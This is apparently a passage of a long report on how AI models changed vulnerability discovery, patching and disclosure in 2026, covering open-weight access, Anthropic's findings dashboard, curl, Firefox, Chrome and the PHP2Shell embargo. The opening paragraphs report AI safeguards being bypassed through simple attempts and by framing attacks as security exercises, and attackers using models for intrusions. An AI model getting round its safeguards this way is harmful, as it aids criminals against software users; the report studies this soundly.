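Supporters of restricted access mainly want to give trusted organisations time to find and fix flaws with the best model before criminals have anything as good. The developer of a closed model can also watch how customers use it, ban those who misuse it and improve its safeguards. The developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time against simple attempts to get round them. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Epoch AI also found that no provider's safeguards interrupted its work, which it had described to the model as a security exercise.

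Critics can reply that criminals don't need the best model. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague, unskilled instructions and let them work out most of the intrusion. It argues that a model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same. Closed models' safeguards also fail, though their developers can at least fix them. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

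Restrictions also keep the best tools from most defenders. Anthropic's partners are large organisations or look after important software, and the two picparse volunteers would probably not be among them. Open-weight models let anyone search their own code without sending it to another company. They are also often much cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

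According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the case for banning models like GLM-5.3 was weaker because no serious attacks had been publicly linked to it by 6 October. By the end of the month, after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, he was reconsidering in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). A month without known attacks was not strong evidence, because people can rarely tell from an exploit which model helped to write it.

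The length of the lag matters to both sides. If a partner finds a flaw one month into the head start and the vendor takes 96 to 119 days to fix it (the range of yearly medians that Lbath and colleagues found), a four-month head start ends before the fix is ready. A seven-month head start leaves two or three months to install the fix, but a company may need more than six months to update 90% of its machines. Chrome's developers fix most reported flaws within about two months and update users automatically, so they could finish in time even with a four-month head start.

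Restricted access therefore helps most with software that was already quick to repair. It could even make the hospital scanner less safe, because partners' discoveries lead to published fixes, and GLM-5.3 can turn some published fixes into exploits long before the hospital installs them. Restricting closed models for longer wouldn't solve this, because the lag depends on when someone else releases an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights while selected security partners evaluated it, but only for two weeks, which is less time than the typical Firefox fix in Anthropic's test waited for release.

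## Large AI searches of real software and how much was fixed

Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview and also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Both efforts help only if someone fixes the vulnerabilities the model finds. By November 2026, Anthropic and several other organisations had published enough data to estimate roughly how often that happened.

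### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings in open-source software. The totals as of 2 November 2026 cover a year of searching with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
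| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude found, before anyone checked it. Only 1.7% of the candidates led to a patch, but most never reached anyone who could have fixed them.

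Anthropic reports flaws in two ways, so the stages also don't form a single sequence. Six outside firms reproduce candidates, judge their severity and write reports on the real ones. Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 went through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. Some of those reports may be false.

The firms had confirmed 4,147 more flaws than they had reported. Some were already known or were bugs that the maintainers were unlikely to fix, both of which Anthropic counts as confirmed. Others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms couldn't report them fast enough, or because maintainers were busy. Anthropic considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more, and by May some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

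Anthropic says human review limits its output. Roughly 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported directly, so the queue for review is the longest. But hiring more reviewers would lead to more fixes only if maintainers had time to act on the extra reports.

### How far the counts can be trusted

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data looked fishy, and that Anthropic hadn't released the details needed to check it.

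Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Until the disclosure window closes, it withholds the details but publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that it can't alter them later without detection. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard for the security company VulnCheck in September. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. The ledger contained 82 CVE records, while Anthropic's separate list of CVE records had 70.

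The ledger may simply have been incomplete when Garrity checked it, since it had 2,736 entries then and 7,349 by November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises it at the end of the audit, so it has an interest in making other sources look unreliable, but the conflicting totals were all on Anthropic's own pages.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Someone else may have reported these first, or the maintainers may have found them on their own. This is some evidence of rediscovery, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many findings Garrity could check. It also suggests a risk in leaving flaws in a queue, since others may find them in the meantime. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at its pace so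 far. The backlog has since grown, from about 21,400 unreported candidates in May to 32,900 in November.

Of the flaws in the audit that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects' own rules for rating severity, which Claude doesn't see. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), which describes another large AI search, also reports that models rate everything as critical unless given guidance.

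The outside firms appear to agree with Claude much more, accepting 96% of its high and critical ratings in the dashboard's comparison. But that comparison covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes severe ones, so many that the firms downgraded are probably missing. The figures from May don't have this problem. Of 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers found that 62% were that serious and 9% weren't real flaws.

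Overrated severity wastes maintainers' time, because a label that Claude puts on nine flaws in ten doesn't help them choose which to fix first.

### Whether the missing fixes are just late

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, some projects fixed flaws without announcing it (so Anthropic had to search for the patches with Claude), and maintainers were overloaded.

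The first reason no longer applies to those reports, which were more than five months old by 2 November. Lbath and colleagues break down the 629 patches into 464 for flaws that a firm had reviewed and 165 for flaws that Anthropic reported directly. In May, 1,129 of the reports were direct. Even if all 165 patches were for flaws in that group, maintainers had fixed only about 15% of it. If Anthropic had missed half of the patches, the maximum would be 29%. It could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many reports duplicated others and stopped counting them. A pending deadline therefore doesn't explain why most of the early direct reports remained unfixed.

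Late reporting is still a plausible explanation for why some reviewed reports were unfixed in November. Anthropic had sent only 467 reviewed reports by May, and maintainers could in principle have fixed nearly all of those by November, leaving mostly recent ones unfixed.

The pace of patching suggests that the capacity to repair flaws is the bottleneck for these projects. If the dashboard's totals are right, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between late May and late August, and about 90 a month from then until November. Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. If a lack of reports had been holding maintainers back, they would probably have fixed more each month as reports accumulated. Alternatively, maintainers may have already fixed the flaws they cared about and thought the rest weren't worth the effort.

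### Companies that search their own code

A company that searches its own software doesn't have to convince outsiders that a flaw is real, and it already employs people who can fix it.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how this worked for Firefox. After dealing with the flaws Anthropic had found with Opus 4.6, Mozilla built its own search system on the machines it used for fuzzing. Each virtual machine searched one file. Mozilla told the model that there was a bug in that part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Requiring a test removed most of the speculation that had made earlier models' reports useless. The rest of the system discarded duplicates, tracked the bugs and got the fixes into a release. Mozilla adjusted it repeatedly with the engineers who received the bugs.

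Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives a high rating to bugs that cause certain kinds of memory error, without trying to build an exploit, so its ratings aren't directly comparable with those of other projects. One of the 271 bugs resembles the picparse flaw. A web page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit number, and fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

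In 2025 Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mozilla found about 80% of these using AI models, and outsiders reported 41. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla says the work involved long days.

Chrome had a similar jump, with 1,072 security bugs fixed in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google had automated much of the work that follows discovery. Triaging a report used to take a person five to 30 minutes, or longer. Now software filters out spam and duplicates, reproduces the bug, estimates its severity and assigns it to a developer. For most flaws, one AI agent then writes several possible fixes, another picks the best, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result.

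Microsoft also fixed many times more flaws in its own products in its October 2026 update than in its October 2025 update, according to Lbath and colleagues. In May, Anthropic reported that Microsoft expected its updates to keep growing for some time, and that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, another partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

For Firefox and Chrome, finding many more flaws led to many more fixes. This supports claim (a), that discovery had limited how many flaws became known, and suggests that these companies could fix far more than they had been finding. But Mozilla moved people onto the work and Google automated repair while discovery was growing, so this isn't a clean doubling test. The comparison also leaves out what those developers would otherwise have done.

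These numbers also don't show that companies fix a larger share of what they find. Mozilla and Google published how many flaws they fixed but not how many they had found and left unfixed. For Cloudflare, another partner, Anthropic reports 2,000 bugs found, 400 of them high or critical, but not how many were fixed. The partners' total of more than ten thousand serious flaws is also a count of flaws found.

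### Outside programmes that send few reports or many

Lbath and colleagues collected figures for several programmes run by outsiders, showing the share of reports that led to a fix. Google's AI agent Big Sleep looks for flaws in widely used software. FuzzingBrain, an AI system, found 62 flaws in 26 projects. In Patch the Planet, the security company Trail of Bits works with OpenAI to search open-source projects that have volunteered. XBOW's agent sent its reports to companies that pay for them through HackerOne.

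| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | October 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% | February 2026 |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | November 2026 |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | November 2026 |
| XBOW | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | June 2025 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | November 2026 |

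(The two Anthropic rows differ from the dashboard by nine reports each.)

Smaller programmes tend to get a higher share of their reports fixed. This was true before AI agents, when Project Zero had a higher share fixed than syzbot. But the larger programmes produced more fixes in total. Patch the Planet produced six times as many as Big Sleep, and OSS-Fuzz produced far more than Project Zero. Sending fewer reports would have raised Patch the Planet's percentage, but it would have made users safer only if the extra reports were taking maintainers away from more important work.

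XBOW's low share is harder to attribute to overworked volunteers, because it reported to organisations that had invited vulnerability reports. Many of its reports were recent when XBOW published its figures, and the organisations had rejected 28% of the reports they had closed.

Patch the Planet comes closest to separating the steps after discovery. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a plan in which security engineers review the findings and help patch them. In its first week, the programme submitted 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers had accepted 37 of them when Trail of Bits announced the programme. Some of these changes added tests or features and didn't fix security flaws. The maintainers of one project, the web library aiohttp, wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours.

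A later count from Trail of Bits covers 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Of these, 679 had a patch, and maintainers had accepted 472, or 70%, of those patches. The other 207 patches were still open, and the remaining 1,376 issues had no patch.

So the longest queue in this programme was for writing patches, even though engineers had been hired to help write them. Maintainers accepted most of the patches they received. If they would accept the next thousand as readily, paying more people to write patches would lead to more fixes. But the engineers may have started with the issues that maintainers most wanted to fix, in which case maintainers would accept a smaller share of later patches.

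### Programmes that deliver the repair

Google's CodeMender agent finds flaws and writes patches for them. Open-source projects had adopted 72 of its fixes by October 2025, which is evidence that maintainers will accept such patches, but Google's total doesn't include the patches they declined. Google now runs CodeMender and Big Sleep on new changes to Chrome. In May 2026 this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, so no one had to disclose them or deploy patches for them.

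OpenAI's Defense Factory started as a search of the company's own systems. More than 250 people took part, covering over 100 services, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents wrote all the patches. Only 0.53% of fixes were withdrawn, but that rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* doesn't give the number of fixes or say how long OpenAI watched for problems.

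Much of the work happened between discovery and repair. The agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% on running software. Building realistic test environments slowed validation, because a failed test could mean either that the flaw wasn't real or that the software wasn't set up properly. OpenAI also had to find out which team owned each affected service.

OpenAI had a patch gap even for flaws it had found and written fixes for. After developers had accepted a patch, it wasn't always running on all the machines OpenAI controlled.

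### Does it matter whether the finder is also the fixer?

Anthropic argues that companies patch faster than open-source maintainers largely because they are fixing their own code. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Over several months, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Lbath and colleagues also suggest that AI discovery helps most where the fix is made.

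The comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic sells Claude Security and didn't say how many flaws the tool found, how serious they were or how many customers used it. A thousand companies fixing two minor flaws each would produce almost the same total.

Someone outside a project can evidently find a flaw without delaying its repair, provided that the report is good and the recipient has enough staff. Google reported the flaws Big Sleep found to outside maintainers, who fixed 94% of them. In 2026 Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws when the report credited an AI system, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general.

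Differences in severity could explain much of the gap in fix rates between Anthropic's reviewed and direct reports. In May, about 76% of the reviewed reports described high or critical flaws, compared with 16% of the direct ones. Maintainers had patched 14% of the high and critical flaws and 2% of the others. If only severity affected whether a flaw was patched, maintainers would have fixed about 11% of reviewed reports and 4% of direct ones, nearly a threefold difference. The actual difference in November was nearly fivefold. False reports among the direct ones, which were not reviewed, may account for some of the rest. But the effect of severity is hard to separate from that of review, because most severe reports had also been reviewed.

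Big Sleep has been reporting flaws since 2024, so maintainers have had much longer to fix some of its findings than Anthropic's. False reports that maintainers reject have also been dealt with properly, but they don't add to the number of fixes.

Projects in Patch the Planet fixed twice as large a share of the reported issues as projects that received Anthropic's reports, even though Patch the Planet found about 29 issues per codebase and Anthropic sent about seven reports per project. The number of reports therefore doesn't explain the difference on its own. Perhaps the Patch the Planet projects fixed a larger share because they had volunteered and received help with the patches.

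A more plausible claim is that vulnerabilities get fixed when somebody is paid to write and check the fixes. Companies that search their own code usually have staff paid to do this, but two volunteers maintain picparse. Pesoli and colleagues want search programmes to publish the hours that maintainers spend reviewing findings, which would help to test the claim. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't include those hours.

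A better test would compare similar flaws in the same projects. For example, Trail of Bits could randomly choose which of its 1,376 unpatched issues to write patches for, then count how many of the rest the maintainers fix without help.

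## Accounts from maintainers and the people who coordinate disclosure

Search programmes publish how many of their reports led to a fix, but they can't explain why maintainers left the rest unfixed. Some maintainers have written about this themselves, describing what happens after a report arrives, which step takes the time and what other work they drop to handle it. Their accounts don't show how common the problem is, because the people with the most reason to write are overloaded and maintain famous software. Maintainers who easily fix a few reports a year have nothing to write about, and volunteers who no longer read their email won't write either.

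### How good reports replaced bad ones at curl

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, in at least twenty billion installations by the project's own estimate. Daniel Stenberg leads its small team, and his blog is the fullest account of what AI has done to one project's security work.

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne in April 2019. By 2025 only about one report in 20 described a real vulnerability, and many of the others were unchecked chatbot output. Stenberg stopped the payments on 31 January 2026, which *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said rewards gave people too strong a reason to make problems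 up.

In the eight to ten months before May 2026, better AI tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

Somebody with access to the Mythos model ran it on curl for Stenberg, who received the report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team checked them for some hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

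Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. A single search of curl is weak evidence for that, especially because curl is heavily tested and other AI tools had already found its easier flaws, as he acknowledged. He also thought that AI tools were far better than any older code analyser, and that a project that had never used them would probably find a huge number of flaws if it did.

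By then, outsiders with the same kinds of tools were sending curl many good reports. They continued after the payments ended, so money can't have been their only motive. After about four months of this, the maintainers refused vulnerability reports for all of July, except from customers with paid support contracts. They called the break the "summer of bliss" and used it to review waiting contributions, work on neglected parts of the code and take holidays.

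No company bought a support contract to get around the pause. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried, though some may not have heard about the pause. He also couldn't tell whether attackers had gained from it, since a flaw that somebody would have reported in July may have stayed unfixed longer.

Reports resumed on 3 August. curl's next two releases, on 2 September and 14 October, together fixed 31 vulnerabilities. The project had published 188 in the almost 30 years up to May. This is good evidence for claim (a), that discovery had limited how many flaws became known, even in a program people had searched for decades. It is weaker evidence for claim (b), because only one of the 22 flaws fixed in October was high severity.

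By late October, Stenberg was describing all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded, and said that the project was trying not to drown.

### Why a true report can cost more than a false one

Maintainers can close a false report once they have checked it. If the report is true, they also have to agree on its severity, write a fix and a test, work out which old versions have the flaw, write an advisory and time the release. At picparse, checking a report takes an hour and fixing a real flaw takes another five. The volunteers therefore need 25 hours to handle 20 reports if one is real, and 115 hours if 19 are.

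The second case isn't far-fetched. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, the valid share was 97%.

False reports are also easier to discourage. William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week, pointed out that a maintainer can now ban anyone who sends rubbish, because somebody else with a better-run model will soon report the same flaw properly.

Many of the reports that Woodruff receives describe a genuine defect with no clear effect on a typical user. curl has the same problem. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a newer search tool, produced a batch of 45 findings, which *curl on OSS-Scanner* breaks down:

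| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real problem in the code, but only 11% described a vulnerability. That difference may partly explain the gap between Ptacek's near-perfect success rate and Mozilla's acceptance of one report in five.

Stenberg complains that AI tools try endless combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, even if no real application would combine them that way. Fixing such a flaw protects almost nobody. But if the team accepts it as a vulnerability, it still needs a CVE record, and security teams all over the world respond to each curl record by checking and updating their copies. He would like to reject more of these reports.

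AI can also take over some of the checking. The security team for PHP, the programming language that runs most of the world's websites, uses restricted models from OpenAI to reproduce reports, test whether the claimed harm is real and group reports with the same cause. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) says the team published 15 CVE records between July and mid-October and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, couldn't be reproduced or weren't vulnerabilities. A person still decides every case and writes or reviews every patch, and the team still has a backlog.

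People who report flaws can also take on more of the work. Stenberg asks them for a short explanation written by a human, a script that triggers the flaw, and a patch, even if the patch is only 80% right. Maintainers would then spend fewer hours on each report, but they would still have to decide how serious the flaw is and whether the patch is safe.

### Whether a report still deserves special treatment

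Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for Go, Google's programming language. He taught new members that they could ignore any other message from the public but owed a prompt answer to anyone who reported a vulnerability. The reporter was giving them a valuable insight that few people could have had, and was keeping it private while they prepared a fix.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that a reporter's findings and silence are no longer worth much. Maintainers can run a model themselves and get roughly the same mixture of true and false findings that they receive in reports. Attackers can run one too, so a reporter's silence hides little from them. The scarce work is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't do much of that for a maintainer who has no reason to trust their judgement. Valsorda had recently argued that curl's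 pause in July went too far. He still felt uneasy about ignoring a report but could no longer show that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

He also suspects that attackers have the same trouble sorting true findings from false ones. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, because an attacker can try candidates until one works and doesn't have to assess every report as a maintainer does. Building the exploit may still be hard.

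The claim about insight also holds better for some flaws than for others. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison, even the most productive model missed 40% of the flaws. So somebody who used a different model, or had more skill, could report flaws the maintainers wouldn't have found.

Frederik Braun argued in reply to Valsorda that some reports are still special and that projects should define what a good one looks like. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted maintainers to build closer relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda agreed about the most severe reports and those from trusted people, but doubted that building trust would be worth the effort often enough. Avery Pennarun expected easy flaws to run out eventually, which would make finding flaws difficult again. Valsorda replied that he was describing present conditions, which would last at least as long as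 models kept improving.

### What an embargo can still protect

Under a rule that follows Valsorda's reasoning, the Linux kernel treats any bug found with AI assistance as already public. Since 26 October 2026, curl has instead divided reports by severity. It asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on a public page and keeps only the more serious ones private. Over 90% of the reports curl received in the past few years were below high severity, so this change makes most of its security work public.

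If an AI agent finds a serious flaw after a long and expensive search, the kernel's rule makes it public and curl's keeps it secret. Secrecy seems better suited to such a flaw, since few others are likely to have found it and publishing it could do a lot of harm. For a shallow flaw that five people have already reported, secrecy adds work without hiding much.

Stenberg doesn't expect public reports to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. Whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, researchers feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. If the work is public from the start, they can do this before the release. But attackers can also study a minor flaw for some weeks before most users get the fix.

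Even a small leak can now end an embargo. In August 2026 a rumour that a flaw existed was enough for an AI agent to find it. If a rumour names a component, the agent can work out which files to read, and experts' worry is evidence that the search is worth continuing. Before AI agents, someone who heard the same rumour would usually have needed rare skill and weeks of work to use it.

Still, embargoes sometimes hold. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the high-severity curl flaw, which could let a malicious server run code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. The team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It told users to expect the disclosure of a serious flaw and warned Linux distributors and paying customers in advance. The flaw stayed secret for 29 days, until the team published the details with the fix on 14 October. Stenberg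 thought an attack would probably only crash curl, because running code depended on several unlikely conditions, so attackers may have had little reason to look for it.

An embargo also gives distributors time to build and test their own versions, so that many users can install the fix on the day the flaw becomes public. It keeps the flaw from attackers who would exploit a published one but wouldn't pay to search for one.

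Small projects may struggle to run an embargo at all. Many of them receive private reports on GitHub. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that GitHub has no field for an embargo's end date. The maintainer and the reporter have to agree on the date and track it themselves.

### PHP2Shell

The most closely watched embargo of 2026 covered two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell. An attacker who exploited them could run code on a web server without logging in. More than 70% of websites use PHP by some estimates, and almost every request to those sites passes through the code that contained the flaws.

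PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws for two years, since an outside audit reported it in 2024, but at the time nobody knew how to use it to run code. Each possible fix risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes to many add-ons. The security team worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted for months, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

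On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which had been searching PHP as part of Patch the Planet, reported both flaws. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits. Mihail Kirov, who had worked on the 2024 audit, writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that three teams independently built a working attack within six weeks. Fixing the flaws then became the top priority for everyone at the PHP Foundation who worked on security.

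This fits poorly with a simple account of discovery as the bottleneck. The flaw was discovered in 2024, but people acted only when they had proof that an attacker could use it. Producing that proof took much more skill before AI could do it. If validation includes finding out how bad a flaw is, PHP's delay came from validation and from deciding how to fix the flaw.

The three attacks within six weeks also suggest a high rate of rediscovery. But the teams were looking at PHP in the same months, some in connection with the same programme, and probably with similar models. Two people could be far less likely to find the same flaw in a less popular program.

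The embargo then came apart over several days:

- On 17 October somebody tried to use the flaws against a decoy server run by Amazon. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon as saying that it didn't know how the attacker had learned of them, or whether the attempt could have worked on a real system.
- On 19 October rumours appeared on social media. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies circulated after Calif had deleted it.
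- On 20 October people began sharing their own attempts at an exploit. The PHP Foundation examined several and found none that worked.
- Early on 21 October the company Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, released software containing it. More attempts reached Amazon's decoys that night, apparently from several attackers.
- At 14:00 UTC that day PHP released the patches, a day earlier than planned.

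A forum user who spread the news early had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline until they could install the patches.

The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of giving attackers a fix to study while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploits had justified releasing early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. Amazon's evidence gives Lorenc some support, since somebody evidently had information about the flaws by 17 October. But nobody has shown that a working exploit was in use before the patches came out, and Chainguard's release protected only its own customers.

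PHP2Shell had been secret for 67 days when the attempt on Amazon's decoy occurred, and for 71 when the patches came out. Without an extension, Anthropic's new 30-day deadline would have made it public more than a month before PHP had a fix ready. But keeping it secret for 71 days was also risky, because three teams were able to build the attack.

The damage was smaller than people had feared. The computer scientist Steve Bagley explained that the attack is unreliable on a busy server because other visitors' requests tend to disturb the order in which PHP handles things. Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts. A decoy server recorded the first confirmed successful attack in the days after the release, and researchers at the company Dream found signs of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers. The embargo, the rush to patch and the difficulty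 of the attack may all have limited the damage, but nobody can separate their effects.

Many servers will stay exposed because PHP issues patches only for version 8.2 and later. At least 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses that VirusTotal identified as running PHP had older versions. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

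Two days after the emergency release, PHP disclosed another flaw that let attackers run code on a server, this time without a fix. According to The Hacker News, it affected only unusual set-ups, and users could protect themselves by turning off one feature until the next routine release. When a simple workaround exists, a project can sometimes avoid choosing between secrecy and exposure.

The Foundation called the two-year delay a structural failure and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). It would receive that money, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But the history supports the diagnosis fairly well, since only a few developers knew the code deeply enough to repair it, and all of them had other responsibilities. The Foundation also changed its procedures so that serious flaws with stalled fixes would reach its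 leadership sooner, a problem that money alone wouldn't have solved.

PHP2Shell may make embargoes look worse than they usually are. It became news because the software was widely used and details leaked before the embargo ended. When an embargo on a lesser-known library holds, it ends with an advisory that few people read.

### Queues at the institutions that projects share

A project that fixes a flaw quickly may still have to wait for another organisation to assign the flaw a CVE identifier. Some projects have permission to assign identifiers for their own software, including PHP since 2019 and, more recently, curl. Others often rely on GitHub, which assigns identifiers for projects that use its advisory system. Daubois says GitHub's queue has grown so long that some reviews take weeks. A project can release the patch without an identifier, but companies whose software looks for CVE records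 may not notice that they need the patch.

A project that controls its own CVE identifiers can still face disputes over them. In December 2025 curl's maintainers fixed a bug that mattered only if somebody used an internet address with a misplaced dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. They decided that it wasn't a vulnerability. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, the organisation that helps run the CVE programme. In February, May and June, MITRE asked curl to explain its decision, and then agreed with it. The appeal took more than four months and didn't improve anyone's security, because curl had already fixed the bug.

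Stenberg has considered ignoring all low-severity flaws, but if curl refuses to issue a record for a real one, somebody else can. The programme's rules also require organisations to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. When somebody pointed this out before the July pause, Stenberg said that curl would ignore reports anyway and that the programme could assign an identifier itself in an emergency, which it did not need to do.

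The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and lists of affected products to new CVE records, and many companies' scanners depend on this information. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, cut back this work sharply in early 2024, and a large backlog built up. Part of the shortage in these shared services therefore began before AI agents were finding many flaws.

A bounty makes sense when a buyer wants people to find more vulnerabilities than they would for free. curl stopped paying bounties when most reports were bad. It didn't resume when most were good, because unpaid reporters were already sending more than it could handle. Rewarding accepted patches, or hours spent checking other people's reports, would pay for the work that is now scarce.

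### A weakness that no quick patch can remove

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies told the US government before the public. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

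The picparse flaw is a mistake in one program, and its maintainers can fix it by correcting a line. A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, even the carefully written ones. Two machines can switch to a new algorithm only if both support it, so a website that serves old devices has to keep accepting the old one. Switching also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

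Coordinated disclosure doesn't fit this case well. There is no single maintainer to tell, and a deadline of 30 or 90 days wouldn't give everyone time to switch algorithms. The discovery is also hard to keep secret, since two companies made such discoveries separately and others may follow. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery didn't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Users needed those facts to judge their risk, but even such limited facts narrow the search for anyone trying to repeat the discovery.

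If the companies had said nothing, few organisations would have had a reason to hurry. The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to speed up their move to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. The replacement algorithms existed before anyone announced the weaknesses, but both companies still expect to need months to install them. A hospital can't start until the makers of its scanners and other equipment support the new algorithms.

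## Public vulnerability records in 2026

The CVE catalogue covers far more software than the projects whose maintainers have written about their work. In 2026 it received more than twice as many new records as in the same months of 2025, partly because more flaws were found and partly because of changes in who publishes records and when.

### What a record counts

A CVE record means that an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers judged a flaw to be a vulnerability and published an entry for it. More than 460 organisations had that authority by 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). They include software makers, open-source projects, bug bounty programmes and security companies, and they differ in what they accept and how quickly they publish.

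Records show when a flaw became public, which may be long after somebody found it. An audit reported one of the PHP2Shell flaws in 2024, but it became public in October 2026. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) agrees with a comment that people had found 3% of history's critical software bugs in the previous month. Those bugs were published that month, but people may have found many of them much earlier.

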